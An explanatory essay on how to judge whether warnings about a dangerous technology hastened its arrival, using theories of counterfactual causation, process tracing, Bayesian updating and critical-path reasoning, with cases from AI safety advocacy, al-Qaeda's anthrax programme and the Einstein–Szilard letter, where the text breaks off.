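# Judging whether warnings caused faster development of a technology

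## What does it mean to say that a warning sped up a technology?

People who warn that a technology is dangerous are sometimes accused of speeding up its development. A warning here means a statement, made to the public or to people with power over resources, that a technology is or may become dangerous. The best-known older case is the atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, prepared with the physicist Leo Szilard, that alerted President Franklin Roosevelt to the possibility of uranium bombs and to German interest in uranium. Six years later the United States had built atomic bombs and dropped two of them. Critics now make a similar accusation against people who argued in the 2000s and 2010s that artificial intelligence could be catastrophic, because some of those who listened later founded or funded the companies that build it.

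Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made this charge simply in February 2023, perhaps half as a compliment, when he wrote that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (the newsletter Smoking Robot reproduced the post). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a writer who was among the first to argue that such machines could wipe out humanity. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI and with helping DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, get funding. According to Ara's *Will AI lead us to extinction*, Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became its first major investor. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that Altman called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Scott Alexander (2022) made a more general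 claim in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, that the best companies at advancing AI "got started by AI safety proponents, for AI safety related reasons".

The usual reply is that somebody else would have built the same technology without the people who gave the warnings. By the spring of 1939, physicists in several countries had read about nuclear fission and could work out what a chain reaction might do. Customers were already paying for neural networks, the kind of software behind modern AI, and computer chips kept getting cheaper.

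The accusation that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find money and the reply that somebody would have built the technology anyway can both be true, which may be why arguments between the two sides get stuck. Neither claim establishes how the money affected when the technology would be built.

### From a warning to an earlier arrival

To say that a warning sped up a technology means that someone with power over resources heard the warning, made a different decision because of it, and so moved money, people or materials. It also means that the technology then arrived sooner than it would have if those resources had stayed where they were. Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Evidence about who heard a warning is often the easiest to find, since letters survive and people like to recall who impressed them, and it can easily be mistaken for evidence of the other claims.

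An official can read a warning carefully and then do exactly what they had already planned to do. David Lewis's *Causation as Influence* (2000) discusses a similar example. A sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers hear both orders, but they know they must obey the senior officer, so they advance because of the major's order and not the sergeant's. In the same way, a president might receive a scientist's warning and a recommendation from the general staff in the same week. We can't conclude that the warning persuaded the president just because the president heard it and then acted as if persuaded.

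Decisions also don't always move resources. A government may respond to an alarming letter by setting up a committee that has almost no budget and reports once a year.

The link between resources and the finishing date is the hardest to establish. Every large project has a critical path, the slowest chain of necessary steps, which sets that date. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a device needs a special fuel, which takes five years to produce, and a design, which takes three, and that both jobs start together. A frightened sponsor pays for more designers, who finish in two years instead of three, but the device still arrives in year five. Had the sponsor put the same money into the fuel plant, it might have saved a year. Resources may also just move between projects. If the sponsor hires ten engineers away from a rival team with the same goal, one project gains roughly what the other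 loses, and the technology may arrive no sooner.

### Defining acceleration

Acceleration is the time between when a technology arrived and when it would have arrived without the cause in question. For a warning, this is a subtraction:

*acceleration = arrival date without the warning − actual arrival date*

A warning sped up a technology if the technology arrived earlier than it would have without the warning. If it arrived in 1945 and would otherwise have arrived in 1947, the warning sped it up by two years. If the two dates are the same, the warning made no difference to the timing, even if it frightened many people. If the actual date is the later one, the warning delayed the technology. If the technology would never have arrived without the warning, there is no second date to compare, and the stronger accusation, that the technology exists only because of the warning, is correct.

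Two dates in Alexander's essay show what the formula does and does not capture. Alexander was asking whether people worried about AI should try to slow down the more cautious companies, and compared a world in which OpenAI reaches superintelligence in 2040 with one in which Facebook reaches it in 2044. The years are made up, as Alexander pointed out, and the real ones might be as far apart as 2030 and 2060. Somebody builds superintelligence in both worlds, but a thirty-year delay gives people much more time to prepare than a four-year delay. The worlds also differ in who builds it, which dates can't express.

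Measuring how much a warning sped up a technology requires choosing which event counts as the technology's arrival. The American bomb project produced a controlled chain reaction in December 1942, tested a bomb in July 1945 and took several more years to accumulate a large stockpile. Any of these could count as the arrival of nuclear weapons. With AI, a laboratory may train a model and describe it in a research paper long before anyone sells a product based on it. A cause can change the date of one such event without changing another. Extra physicists might bring the first test forward without enlarging the stockpile three years later, because its size depends on how fast factories produce uranium and plutonium. A claim that a warning sped up a technology by two years can therefore be checked only if it specifies which event came sooner, such as the first test, a working product or a stockpile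 of a stated size.

The phrase "without the warning" also needs to be defined, because it could mean without one particular letter or without every letter, lecture and article on the subject. Removing one letter is a much smaller change, and it may make no difference if other people were about to give the same warning.

### The but-for test

The natural way to check whether a warning caused anything is the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if, without it, the outcome would not have happened, or not when it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* traces the idea to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 of a cause and its effect that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". David Lewis built the best-known modern theory on this idea in 1973.

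Passing the but-for test is good evidence of causation. *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts* explains that many counterfactual theories start from the assumption that if one event would not have occurred without another, distinct event, the second was a cause of the first. But many uninteresting things also pass the test. A smoker with lung cancer would not have it without smoking, but would not have it without lungs either, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that common sense treats the lungs as a background condition. A warning that passes the test is therefore one of many things that do, including the discovery of the neutron.

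Failing the test is harder to interpret. A real cause fails the strict version, which omits the words "or not then", whenever something else would have produced the same outcome without it. The reply "it was coming anyway" therefore does not by itself rule out the warning as a cause. Philosophers distinguish two ways a real cause can fail the strict test.

In overdetermination, two or more causes are each enough to produce the outcome. For example, lightning strikes a dry forest at the same moment as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned the forest down. As *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out, stopping the arsonist would not have prevented the fire. Stopping the lightning would not have prevented it either, so a naive user of the test would have to conclude that nothing caused the fire. Theorists agree that this is wrong but disagree on what to say instead.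 In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, the lightning and the match each count as a cause. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026), which uses a later version of the same kind of theory, only the two together count as a cause, and each gets half the responsibility. Lewis thought that ordinary judgement gives no clear answer in such cases and set them aside. Whether the match made the fire happen sooner is a separate question from how to share out credit, and its answer is quite clear. Without the match, the forest would have burned at the same time, so the match did not bring the fire forward at all.

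Preemption is different because one cause produces the effect before a second, waiting cause can. In Lewis's example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, and Billy's then flies through the place where the bottle used to be. Everyone agrees that Suzy broke the bottle. Yet it would have shattered a moment later without her throw, so her throw fails the strict test just as Billy's does. Restoring the words "or not then" to the test helps, because the bottle would have lasted slightly longer without Suzy's throw but would have broken at the same time without Billy's. The philosopher L. A. Paul proposed a change of this kind in 1998, and Lewis adopted and extended it. The change counts Suzy's throw as a cause only because Billy's rock was slower. If Billy had held his rock back when he saw her throw, but would otherwise have broken the bottle at the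 same instant, the timed test would fail too.

Preemption also makes it hard to prove acceleration by checking each link in a causal chain separately. Each event in a chain can depend on the one before it without the last event depending on the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two marksmen who agree to shoot a dictator. A fires, and B, seeing A pull the trigger, does not. A's bullet would not be in flight if A had not fired. The death depends on that bullet, because B has stood down by the time it is in flight, so the dictator would live if it vanished. But the death does not depend on A's firing, because if A had not fired, B would have.

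Suppose a warning leads an investor to back a laboratory, and a second investor, who was about to back a similar one, sees that the field is taken and buys property instead. Closing the laboratory would then delay the technology by years, and the laboratory would not exist without the warning. But without the warning, the second investor would have backed a similar laboratory, so the technology might not have arrived any later. Everyone involved could therefore sincerely say "we would not have started without the warning" or "nobody else was doing this" even if the warning did not speed up the technology at all.

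### Hastening

If a technology was going to arrive sooner or later, a warning can at most have hastened it. Lewis argued that hastening an event can still count as causing it. People who say the technology was coming anyway more or less mean the opposite, but by their reasoning nothing ever causes a death, because everyone dies. The Australian outlaw Ned Kelly would have died at some point without the hanging, but it would be very odd to conclude that the hanging did not kill him.

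Most philosophical discussion of hastening concerns a forest fire. It began with Jonathan Bennett's *Event-causation* (1987), and Caroline Torpe Touborg's *Hasteners and delayers* (2018) sets out two versions of the case. In the first, April is dry and lightning burns the forest in May. Without that strike, lightning in June would have burned it. In the second, heavy rain in April leaves the forest too wet to burn in May, and lightning burns it in June. People readily say that the May lightning, which made the forest burn a month earlier, caused the fire, but hardly anyone would say the same of the April rain, which made it burn a month later.

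Bennett took it to be part of the meaning of "cause" that hastening an event counts as causing it and delaying it does not. On his account, to cause a fire is to make it the case that something burns "at a certain time rather than later or never". Penelope Mackie, who made the puzzle well known in a 1992 article, was less sure. She asked why hastening and delaying should differ in this way, and looked for the answer in the different ways they relate to preventing. She was inclined to think that delayers are causes too, and that calling them causes only sounds odd.

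Part of the difficulty is what "the fire" refers to. Lewis distinguished events by how closely they are tied to their date. A fragile event could not have occurred at another time or in another manner. If the June fire is fragile, a fire in May would have been a different event, and the April rain was a cause of the June fire because that fire would not have happened without it. A robust event could have happened earlier or later and still been the same event, as when someone postpones a seminar from October to December and intends to hold the same seminar. If the fire is robust, it would have happened without the rain, only sooner. People often switch between these two ways of speaking, and Lewis doubted that there was any fact about how much delay turns one event into another.

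*Causes and Explanations*, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, draws the same distinction with a small formal model. The variable for the fire is 0 if there is no fire, 1 if there is a fire in May and 2 if there is a fire in June. In the model, the April rain is a cause of the value being 2, but not of it being either 1 or 2, which means the rain is not a cause of there being a fire at all. Asking whether a warning caused the atomic bomb likewise combines two questions, one about when the bomb was built and one about whether it was built at all. A warning may have contributed a lot to there being a bomb in 1945 without affecting whether there would be one by 1960.

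Torpe Touborg proposes that judgements of causation depend on how easily an event could have failed to happen. An event is secure at a given moment if the world would have had to be very different then for the event not to occur. For example, a goal is secure when a footballer shoots at an open net in training, but not when a free kick just squeezes in during a match. Torpe Touborg suggests that people call one event a cause of a later one only if the later event would have been less secure without it.

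The May lightning meets this condition because it added a second strike, besides the one in June, that would have had to be missing for the forest to survive. The April rain did the reverse. It stopped the May strike from starting a fire, which left the fire dependent on the June strike alone, so the forest burned in spite of the rain. Hasteners usually make an event more secure and delayers usually make it less so, but there are exceptions. In one, a traveller plans to visit Greece in October, a change in the teaching schedule rules October out, and the traveller goes in September instead. The change brought the trip forward by a month, but it also removed one of two possible dates. That made the trip less secure, and nobody would call the change a cause of the trip.

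| Earlier event | Effect on the date | Outcome without the earlier event | Ordinary verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning in May | Forest burns in May, not June | Less secure | A cause |
| Heavy rain in April | Forest burns in June, not May | More secure | Not a cause |
| October teaching schedule changes | Trip in September, not October | More secure | Not a cause |
| Antidote for a snakebite, to which the patient has a fatal reaction | Death twelve hours after the bite, not two | Less secure | A cause |
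| Lever sends a train down the shorter of two tracks | Arrival at noon, not five past | Equally secure | Irrelevant |

The proposal fits these cases well, but it gives only a necessary condition for calling something a cause, and it relies on judging which of two imagined worlds is further from the real one. Torpe Touborg leaves open whether security has any absolute measure, so we can't use the proposal to calculate how many years sooner a technology arrived because of a warning.

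Warnings can take more than one of these forms. If a warning brings in a sponsor three years before another would have started, and the other sponsor remains available, it works like the May lightning. But warnings might instead persuade a government to ban a technology from 2030, and a company that had planned to build it in 2031 might build it in 2029 to beat the ban. The warnings would then have brought the technology forward by two years. They would also have closed off the later route, making the technology less certain to arrive at all. Most people would say that the company built it in spite of the warnings, but anyone counting on those two years to prepare would still have lost them.

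"Did warnings cause it?" and "did warnings bring it forward, and by how much?" can therefore have different answers. The second question is the one to estimate, because the answer to the first depends on how tightly the speaker ties an event to its date and on intuitions about security that reasonable people may not share. The first is also too easy to answer yes if any shift in timing is enough. Lewis observed that almost everything before an event slightly affects when and how it happens, even the gravitational pull of a distant planet on Suzy's rock, and he proposed looking at how large the differences are. A warning that brought the first bomb test forward by an afternoon and one that brought it forward by five years would both have hastened it, but only the second would have mattered much to the course of a war.

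## How can anyone tell what would have happened without the warning?

To work out how much a warning sped up a technology's arrival, we need to know when the technology would have arrived without the warning. We can't observe that date. Historians and political scientists face the same problem when they study wars and revolutions, and they have developed rules for reasoning about what would have happened otherwise and ways to learn more from the available evidence. These methods can rule out some answers and show that others are more likely, but they can't give an exact date.

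### Rules for imagining a different past

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some past event had been different. In 1996, the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin set out the first systematic rules for judging counterfactuals. Levy revised and extended them in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015).

The best-known rule is to change as little as possible. The plot to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914 nearly failed, and beforehand failure was more likely than success. We can therefore imagine the gunman missing without changing anything else about Europe. It is much harder to learn from imagining a democratic Soviet Union in 1945, because whatever had made the country democratic would have changed so much else that nobody could say whether democracy itself had prevented the Cold War. Similarly, imagining that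 one letter was never delivered changes the past far less than imagining that nobody ever worried about nuclear weapons.

It also matters how the imagined change comes about. According to *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History*, David Lewis let the imagined event happen by a small miracle, with no causes of its own, whereas historians ask what could realistically have led to it. For example, Yuen Foong Khong asked whether Britain might have confronted Hitler in 1938. Neville Chamberlain was far too confident in appeasement to have taken a tougher line, so Khong imagined a different prime minister, such as Winston Churchill.

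The reason we imagine for a warning's absence can determine the answer before the analysis begins. Suppose a scientist wrote a letter warning about a new weapon. We could imagine that the letter was never written because the scientist fell ill that month, or because the physics behind it was wrong. If the physics was wrong, there would be no weapon either, but we would learn nothing about what the letter did. To isolate the warning's effect, we have to remove the warning and keep the discovery that prompted it.

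Levy also asks for a clear statement of the alternative. In the 1914 example, it matters whether the gunman missed altogether or missed the archduke and killed his wife, and whether "no war" means no war between Austria and Serbia or no world war. But a more detailed scenario is less likely to be right, because each added step might not happen. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has about a one-in-three chance of being true. With ten steps, the chance falls to about one in nine.

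This is also why Levy recommends predicting only a short way ahead. That advice is hard to follow for technologies, since a warning and a finished product may be ten years apart. A claim that a ministry would have spent less the following year is much safer than a claim about when it would have had a working device. But Levy allows that some trends, such as the overall value of the stock market, are easier to predict over long periods than short ones. If the falling price of a component is such a trend, it may be a better guide to when the technology would have arrived without the warning than a detailed story about who would have done what.

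The imagined world also has to be consistent. The economic historian Robert Fogel calculated that the American economy of 1890 would have been only slightly smaller without railways, partly because people would have developed other transport, including the motor car. Jon Elster objected that a country with the technology to build cars could also have built railways. Zhao, in *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule*, gives a somewhat different version of this objection, in which something that did the same job as railways would have appeared anyway. Both versions apply to warnings. If we imagine a world without a particular warning, we can't keep a laboratory that existed only because of it, or that laboratory's discoveries, but we also can't assume that nobody else would have opened one.

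### Would history have returned to its course?

In February 1965 Vietnamese communist forces attacked an American base at Pleiku, and many people regard the attack as an important cause of American escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, implied that the attack hardly mattered. "Pleikus are like streetcars", he said, meaning that another would come along soon. Levy uses the remark to illustrate a rule that is especially important for technology, that one should ask whether some later event would have returned history to its earlier path.

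In science, many other causes might have produced the same result. Zhao describes a dispute about Peter Bowler's book *Darwin Deleted*, which imagines the nineteenth century without Charles Darwin. Bowler concluded that theories of evolution would still have appeared, but that natural selection would have played a much smaller part in them. The historian Bob Richards replied that another naturalist, such as Alfred Russel Wallace, would probably have developed a theory very similar to Darwin's.

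Even if an event is removed from history, people may also deliberately bring about the same outcome. Richard Ned Lebow has argued that if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had lived, Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany into a defensive strategy by 1917, making a world war much less likely. Levy answers that German leaders would have seen this coming and had a strong reason to fight before it happened. Investors also respond to each other, so if we remove one, we have to ask what a rival would have done.

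Two people can follow all these rules and still reach opposite conclusions, so Levy's last rule is to test rival counterfactuals against each other. Elman, Ferguson and Mueller (2017), in *Forum on "Symposium on Counterfactual Analysis"*, report how the political scientist Frank Harvey does this. People who blame George W. Bush for the 2003 Iraq War usually compare the real world with one in which Al Gore is president and there is no war. Harvey argues that they should also consider one in which Gore is president and the war still happens. After studying Gore's beliefs, likely advisers and political environment, he found that world more plausible. Anyone who claims that a warning sped up a technology should likewise try to write the strongest account of how the technology would have arrived on the same date without the warning.

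Elman and colleagues also describe the historian Francis Gavin's worry that thought experiments favour causes that are easy to imagine changing, especially individuals and accidents, over large structural ones. A letter is much easier to imagine away than thirty years of falling computer chip prices, so it may look more important than it was.

### The historians' objection

Some historians think it is a waste of time to ask what would have happened otherwise. E. H. Carr called counterfactuals "parlour games". As Levy summarises the complaint, people choose their turning points arbitrarily, speculate about what would have followed, and tend to reach conclusions that suit their existing views. The philosopher Michael Oakeshott called counterfactuals "a monstrous incursion of science into the world of history".

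Levy replies that historians can't avoid counterfactuals. Explaining an event means identifying its causes, and nearly every claim about a cause implies something about what would have happened without it. The rules exist to stop people from choosing whichever alternative suits them. Following them doesn't commit anyone to the view that a small change would have altered history, since careful studies such as Harvey's often find that the outcome would have been the same. But Levy accepts that the work is extraordinarily difficult, and compares it to forecasting, which people are not very good at.

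*On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki, 2024) argues that even historians who distrust counterfactuals have already accepted them if they accept causal explanations in history, as they usually do. Virmajoki thinks people worry too much about which change to start from and too little about how to trace what would have followed. For example, in 1919 the British astronomer Arthur Eddington measured how far the sun's gravity bends starlight, and the result made Albert Einstein famous. Eddington was a Quaker who hoped to reconcile British and German scientists after the war, which gave him an unusual reason to promote a theory from Germany. We can easily imagine Eddington without those beliefs, but it is much harder to know whether someone else would have made the measurement that year.

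Carr's complaint about self-serving stories still applies, because people on both sides of the argument about AI have reputations at stake. The historian Niall Ferguson offers a partial remedy, which is to count only the alternatives that people considered and recorded at the time. Levy finds this too strict, because some records disappear and some people are afraid to write things down. Still, an investor's list of rejected companies or a ministry's abandoned plan is much better evidence of what might have happened than a guess made decades later.

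Jeong (2025), in *When to Use Counterfactuals in Causal Historiography*, identifies the situations in which counterfactuals are most useful. One is preemption, as when Suzy's rock broke the bottle before Billy's could. In such cases, people can easily compare a cause with the event it displaced without noticing, so Jeong recommends stating the comparison explicitly. Suppose a warning leads a ministry to fund laboratory A and drop its plan to fund laboratory B. Comparing A with B shows what difference the choice of laboratory made, while comparing A with no laboratory shows what A contributed. To work out when the technology would have arrived without the warning, we have to include B's work, because the ministry would have funded it.

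Jeong also recommends counterfactuals when two or more earlier events seem to have played the same role, because intuitions about causes become unreliable in those cases. Jeong proposes a sequence of tests. If two similar warnings came in the same month, for example, we might imagine removing each one separately and then both together. Removing either one might make no difference, while removing both might delay the technology by two years. Someone who tested only one warning at a time would then wrongly conclude that the warnings had no effect.

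### Process tracing

Much of the best evidence for counterfactual reasoning comes from the case itself. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines process tracing as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. The method resembles detective work, and Collier teaches it with a Sherlock Holmes story. The investigator works out what evidence should exist in letters, minutes, budgets and diaries if each explanation were true, then looks for it.

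Mahoney (2012) explains the two main tests in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*. A hoop test checks for evidence that must exist if the hypothesis is true. For example, a warning that arrived on 10 March can't have caused a minister to approve a project on 1 March. If the warning arrived in February, it could have caused the approval, but the timing doesn't show that it did, because many other letters would have arrived that month too. A smoking-gun test checks for evidence that would be very hard to explain unless the hypothesis were true, such as minutes in which the minister refuses the money, reads the warning and then changes the decision because of it. The absence of such minutes is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because most meetings aren't recorded in that much detail.

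Some hoop tests are harder to pass than others. Mahoney's example is the claim that women have relatively high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If the claim is true, women there should have fairly high rates of literacy and survival, and they do. Because such rates were unusual for an Indian state, they support the claim quite strongly, though they don't prove it. With warnings, whether an official had heard about a danger is an easy test if every newspaper was reporting it. A harder test is whether the official's plans changed after the warning, in a ministry that rarely revised its plans.

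Process tracing is best at showing whether someone heard a warning and whether it changed a decision. It can also trace funding to a laboratory. But documents only record what happened, so even a complete archive won't include the date the technology would have arrived without the warning.

### Updating on a piece of evidence

Few documents fully prove or rule out a hypothesis. Andrew Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, therefore recommends treating the tests as matters of degree and using Bayes' rule. The calculation needs three numbers: how likely the hypothesis seemed before we saw the evidence (the prior), how likely we would be to find that evidence if the hypothesis were true, and how likely we would be to find it if the hypothesis were false.

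Suppose we think there is a 30 per cent chance that a warning changed a government's decision. We then find a memo in which an official gives the warning as the reason. We judge that such a memo would turn up 40 per cent of the time if the warning had mattered and 10 per cent of the time if it hadn't, so the evidence is four times likelier if the warning mattered. Bayes' rule gives:

*(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.12 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 0.63*

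In a hundred hypothetical cases like this one, the warning mattered in 30, and 12 of those left a memo. Of the 70 where it didn't matter, 7 also left a memo. The warning therefore mattered in 12 of the 19 cases with a memo, or 63 per cent. If we had searched and found no memo, our estimate would have fallen to 18 in 81, or about 22 per cent.

People who start with different estimates should reach different conclusions from the same memo. A sceptic who began at 10 per cent should rise to about 31 per cent, and someone who began at 60 per cent should rise to about 86 per cent. A second piece of evidence of the same strength would raise our original 63 per cent to about 87 per cent, but only if it was independent of the first. For example, if one official read another's memoir before writing their own, the two memoirs together are only slightly stronger evidence than the first alone.

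Evidence that seems to fit a hypothesis can count against it. If ministers quoted frightening warnings more often when selling a plan they had already chosen than when a warning had changed their minds, a speech full of such quotations would make it less likely that the warning mattered. Andrew Bennett also shows how to work backwards from a change in confidence to the strength of evidence it implies. Somebody who goes from 40 per cent to 95 per cent confidence after seeing one document is treating that document as about 28 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and may not want to defend that figure.

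The method's weakness is that somebody has to make up the probabilities. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, accept that researchers can't specify them unambiguously, but think the method helps show exactly where scholars disagree. Two historians might find, for example, that they agree about the memo and differ only in their priors. Other researchers have questioned whether the benefits are worth the effort, and Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, defend the method against them. The figure of 0.63 is best treated as a check on consistency, since nobody has measured the probabilities used to calculate it.

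The calculation also treats the hypothesis as either true or false, which can mislead when explanations overlap. Andrew Bennett points out that a sneeze may come from a cold, an allergy, bright light or some combination of them. A government might likewise fund a weapon because of both a warning and a request from its generals, so evidence for the request isn't automatically evidence against the warning. Comparing "the warning made a difference" with "the warning made no difference" is therefore better than comparing the warning with the generals' request.

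### The al-Zawahiri memo

People seldom write down where they got an idea, so conclusive evidence of motive is unusual. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda, provided such evidence in a message to the group's military chief, Muhammad Atif, on 15 April 1999. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces part of it. The journalist Alan Cullison got documents from the group's weapons programme by buying two computers in Kabul, which the seller claimed came from Atif's office.

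Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that, despite their extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew ..." by repeatedly voicing concern that they were simple to make from easily available materials.

The Combating Terrorism Center suggests that this enemy may have been William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of Cohen with the sugar allegedly turned up in Afghanistan too.

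Al-Zawahiri's message is strong evidence that the warnings attracted interest, because he was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to credit Americans with the idea. He and Atif started their biological weapons programme the next month.

It is weaker evidence that al-Qaeda would otherwise have ignored such weapons. The group already had a committee for weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s, so "only became aware" is hard to take quite literally. Harmouch (2026) attributes its work on these weapons to a long-standing ambition to acquire them. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, thought the interest began after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway in 1995. These accounts don't exclude each other, because a group might want a weapon of mass destruction for years and then learn from its enemies' fears which one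 to try.

The memo also does not show that al-Qaeda obtained a weapon any sooner. The programme began with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. Its first microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, failed to obtain a strain of anthrax that causes disease, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. A Malaysian, Yazid Sufaat, then took over the work in a Kandahar laboratory, which the group had to abandon when the American-led invasion began in October 2001. The warnings drew the attention of people who wanted to cause mass casualties, which was bad in itself, but they could not have sped up the arrival of a finished weapon because the group never produced one.

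### When the response came, and how large it was

If a government or company received several signals over a few years, an investigator can compare what it did after each one. The investigator dates every warning, intelligence report and achievement by a rival, then looks for changes in budgets, staff and orders. Suppose a government spends $2 million a year on a technology. After scientists warn about it, the next budget rises to $3 million. A year later a rival country tests a working device, and within weeks spending rises to $90 million. The test probably raised spending far more than the warning did.

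Spending before the warning matters just as much. If a budget had doubled in each of the four years before a warning, we would expect it to double again even without one. We would need to see a break from that trend before giving the warning much credit.

Timing can still be misleading. Large organisations may take a year to turn a decision into spending, so a response to a spring warning might appear only after something else has happened. An early warning might also prompt officials to list suitable sites and scientists, allowing the government to move faster when its rival later tested a device. We would then wrongly give the test all the credit. Finally, a large response shows only that resources moved, possibly to something that was not holding up the technology.

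Al-Qaeda started its programme eighteen months after Cohen's broadcast. The delay fits better with al-Zawahiri's own account of hearing the same fears repeatedly than with an immediate reaction to one television appearance. The programme's tiny budget suggests that al-Qaeda did not at first commit many resources to it.

### Comparing those who heard with those who did not

Another way to estimate what would have happened without a warning is to find similar people who never received it. Ideally, chance would determine which laboratories the warning reached. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken used this kind of chance to study political leaders. They compared successful assassination attempts with failed ones, arguing that whether a bullet hits is largely a matter of luck. Levy reports that successful attempts, unlike failed ones, affected the likelihood of war and of institutional change, which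 is good evidence that individual leaders matter.

A comparison should look at changes over time as well as final results. Suppose two groups of laboratories each employ ten people on a technology. One group hears a warning and grows to twenty, while the other hears no warning and grows to sixteen. The warning may account for four of the first group's ten extra people, but not all ten, because the second group grew without it.

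People are rarely chosen at random to hear a warning. Those who attend a talk about dangerous machines are probably already more interested in those machines than people who stay at home, and they might have started a company anyway. Also, if the laboratories that heard the warning tell the others, or if the others hire more people to keep up with them, the two groups will look alike even though the warning affected both. For an event like the first atomic bomb, there may be no second group to compare.

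Even a rough comparison can be useful. Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo in June and July 1993, more than four years before Cohen held up the bag of sugar, so a violent group could take an interest in anthrax without that particular warning. The cult had money and technical resources but got only a harmless strain used for vaccines. Al-Qaeda also failed to get a suitable strain, and making people more interested in anthrax would not have been enough to remove that obstacle.

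### Forecasts made beforehand

After something has happened, people tend to think it was always likely. Levy calls this hindsight bias and cites the end of the Cold War, which many people thought highly improbable until it happened and inevitable afterwards. The same bias could make a technology seem inevitable in retrospect, which would make the people who gave the warnings seem less responsible for it.

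Forecasts made before the warning can't be biased by knowledge of the result. Levy notes that today's predictions will later serve as historical counterfactuals. If a panel of experts predicted in 2000 that a technology would arrive in 2020, a warning changed the field in 2005, and the technology arrived in 2016, then a first estimate is that the warning sped it up by four years.

The experts' forecast is only a first estimate of what would have happened without the warning, because forecasts are often wrong. If the same experts usually miss by six years in either direction, a four-year error is not unusual and doesn't need a warning to explain it. Other surprises after 2000, such as a cheap new component, might also account for the difference. And if the experts already expected the warning and its effects, their forecast doesn't describe a world without it.

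We can improve the baseline by checking how well the same forecasters did on related technologies that nobody warned about. If those also arrived about four years early, the warning probably had little to do with it. A range of dates is also a better baseline than a single date because it shows how uncertain the forecasters were. If they thought anything from 2012 to 2030 was plausible, an arrival in 2016 is not very surprising.

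### Finding the critical path

All of these methods can show that a warning moved resources without showing how many months those resources saved. To work out the time saved, we need to find the project's critical path, the chain of steps that determines its finishing date.

Suppose a device needs a design, which takes 48 months, and a special material, which takes 40. Two teams start on the same day and don't depend on each other, and assembly takes no time, so the device is ready after 48 months. If a warning leads a government to hire more designers, who finish in 24 months, the device still has to wait for the material. It is then ready after 40 months, so the warning has saved only 8 months, even though it shortened the design work by 24.

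| Change | Design (months) | Material (months) | Device ready after | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 40 | 48 months | – |
| Design time halved | 24 | 40 | 40 months | 8 months |
| Material time halved | 48 | 20 | 48 months | None |
| Both halved | 24 | 20 | 24 months | 24 months |

Halving the time for the material saves no time by itself, but it saves another 16 months once the design is faster. A warning that speeds up one step may therefore shorten development a lot or not at all, depending on what other people are doing to speed up the other steps.

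The answer also depends on which steps have to wait for others. If the designers could not begin until they had the material, the project would take 88 months and halving the design time would save the full 24. In real projects, some design work can usually start at once and some has to wait for tests on the material. An investigator has to work out these dependencies from schedules, progress reports and records of who was waiting for what, and then estimate how long each step would have taken without the extra resources. That estimate is still a counterfactual, but a much more limited one than a claim about the whole history of a technology.

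A warning can make people start earlier without making them work faster, and an earlier start doesn't always lead to an earlier finish. If every step begins a year sooner and nothing else changes, the device is finished a year sooner. But some projects depend on something their sponsors don't control. For example, a company might need computer chips that no manufacturer can make until 2012. A warning that persuades the founders to start in 2005 instead of 2008 gives them three more years to prepare, but if they would have been ready by 2012 anyway, the technology is finished no sooner.

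## Did the Einstein–Szilard letter speed up the American atomic bomb?

The letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 gave US government research on uranium an earlier start, but whether it led to an earlier bomb is much less clear. Roosevelt responded within days of hearing about the letter, but two years passed before American officials seriously tried to build a weapon. For much of that time, the people who ran wartime science doubted that a bomb was worth attempting. They changed their minds mainly because of news from Britain.

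### The letter and the first $6,000

Leo Szilard was worried about atomic bombs before anyone discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled thinking of a chain reaction while crossing a London street in September 1933. If neutrons could split an atom, and each split released two more neutrons, the process would sustain itself. Szilard applied for a patent the next spring. He had read an H. G. Wells novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, so he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. When chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium atoms, Szilard feared that Germany would be the first to use the discovery.

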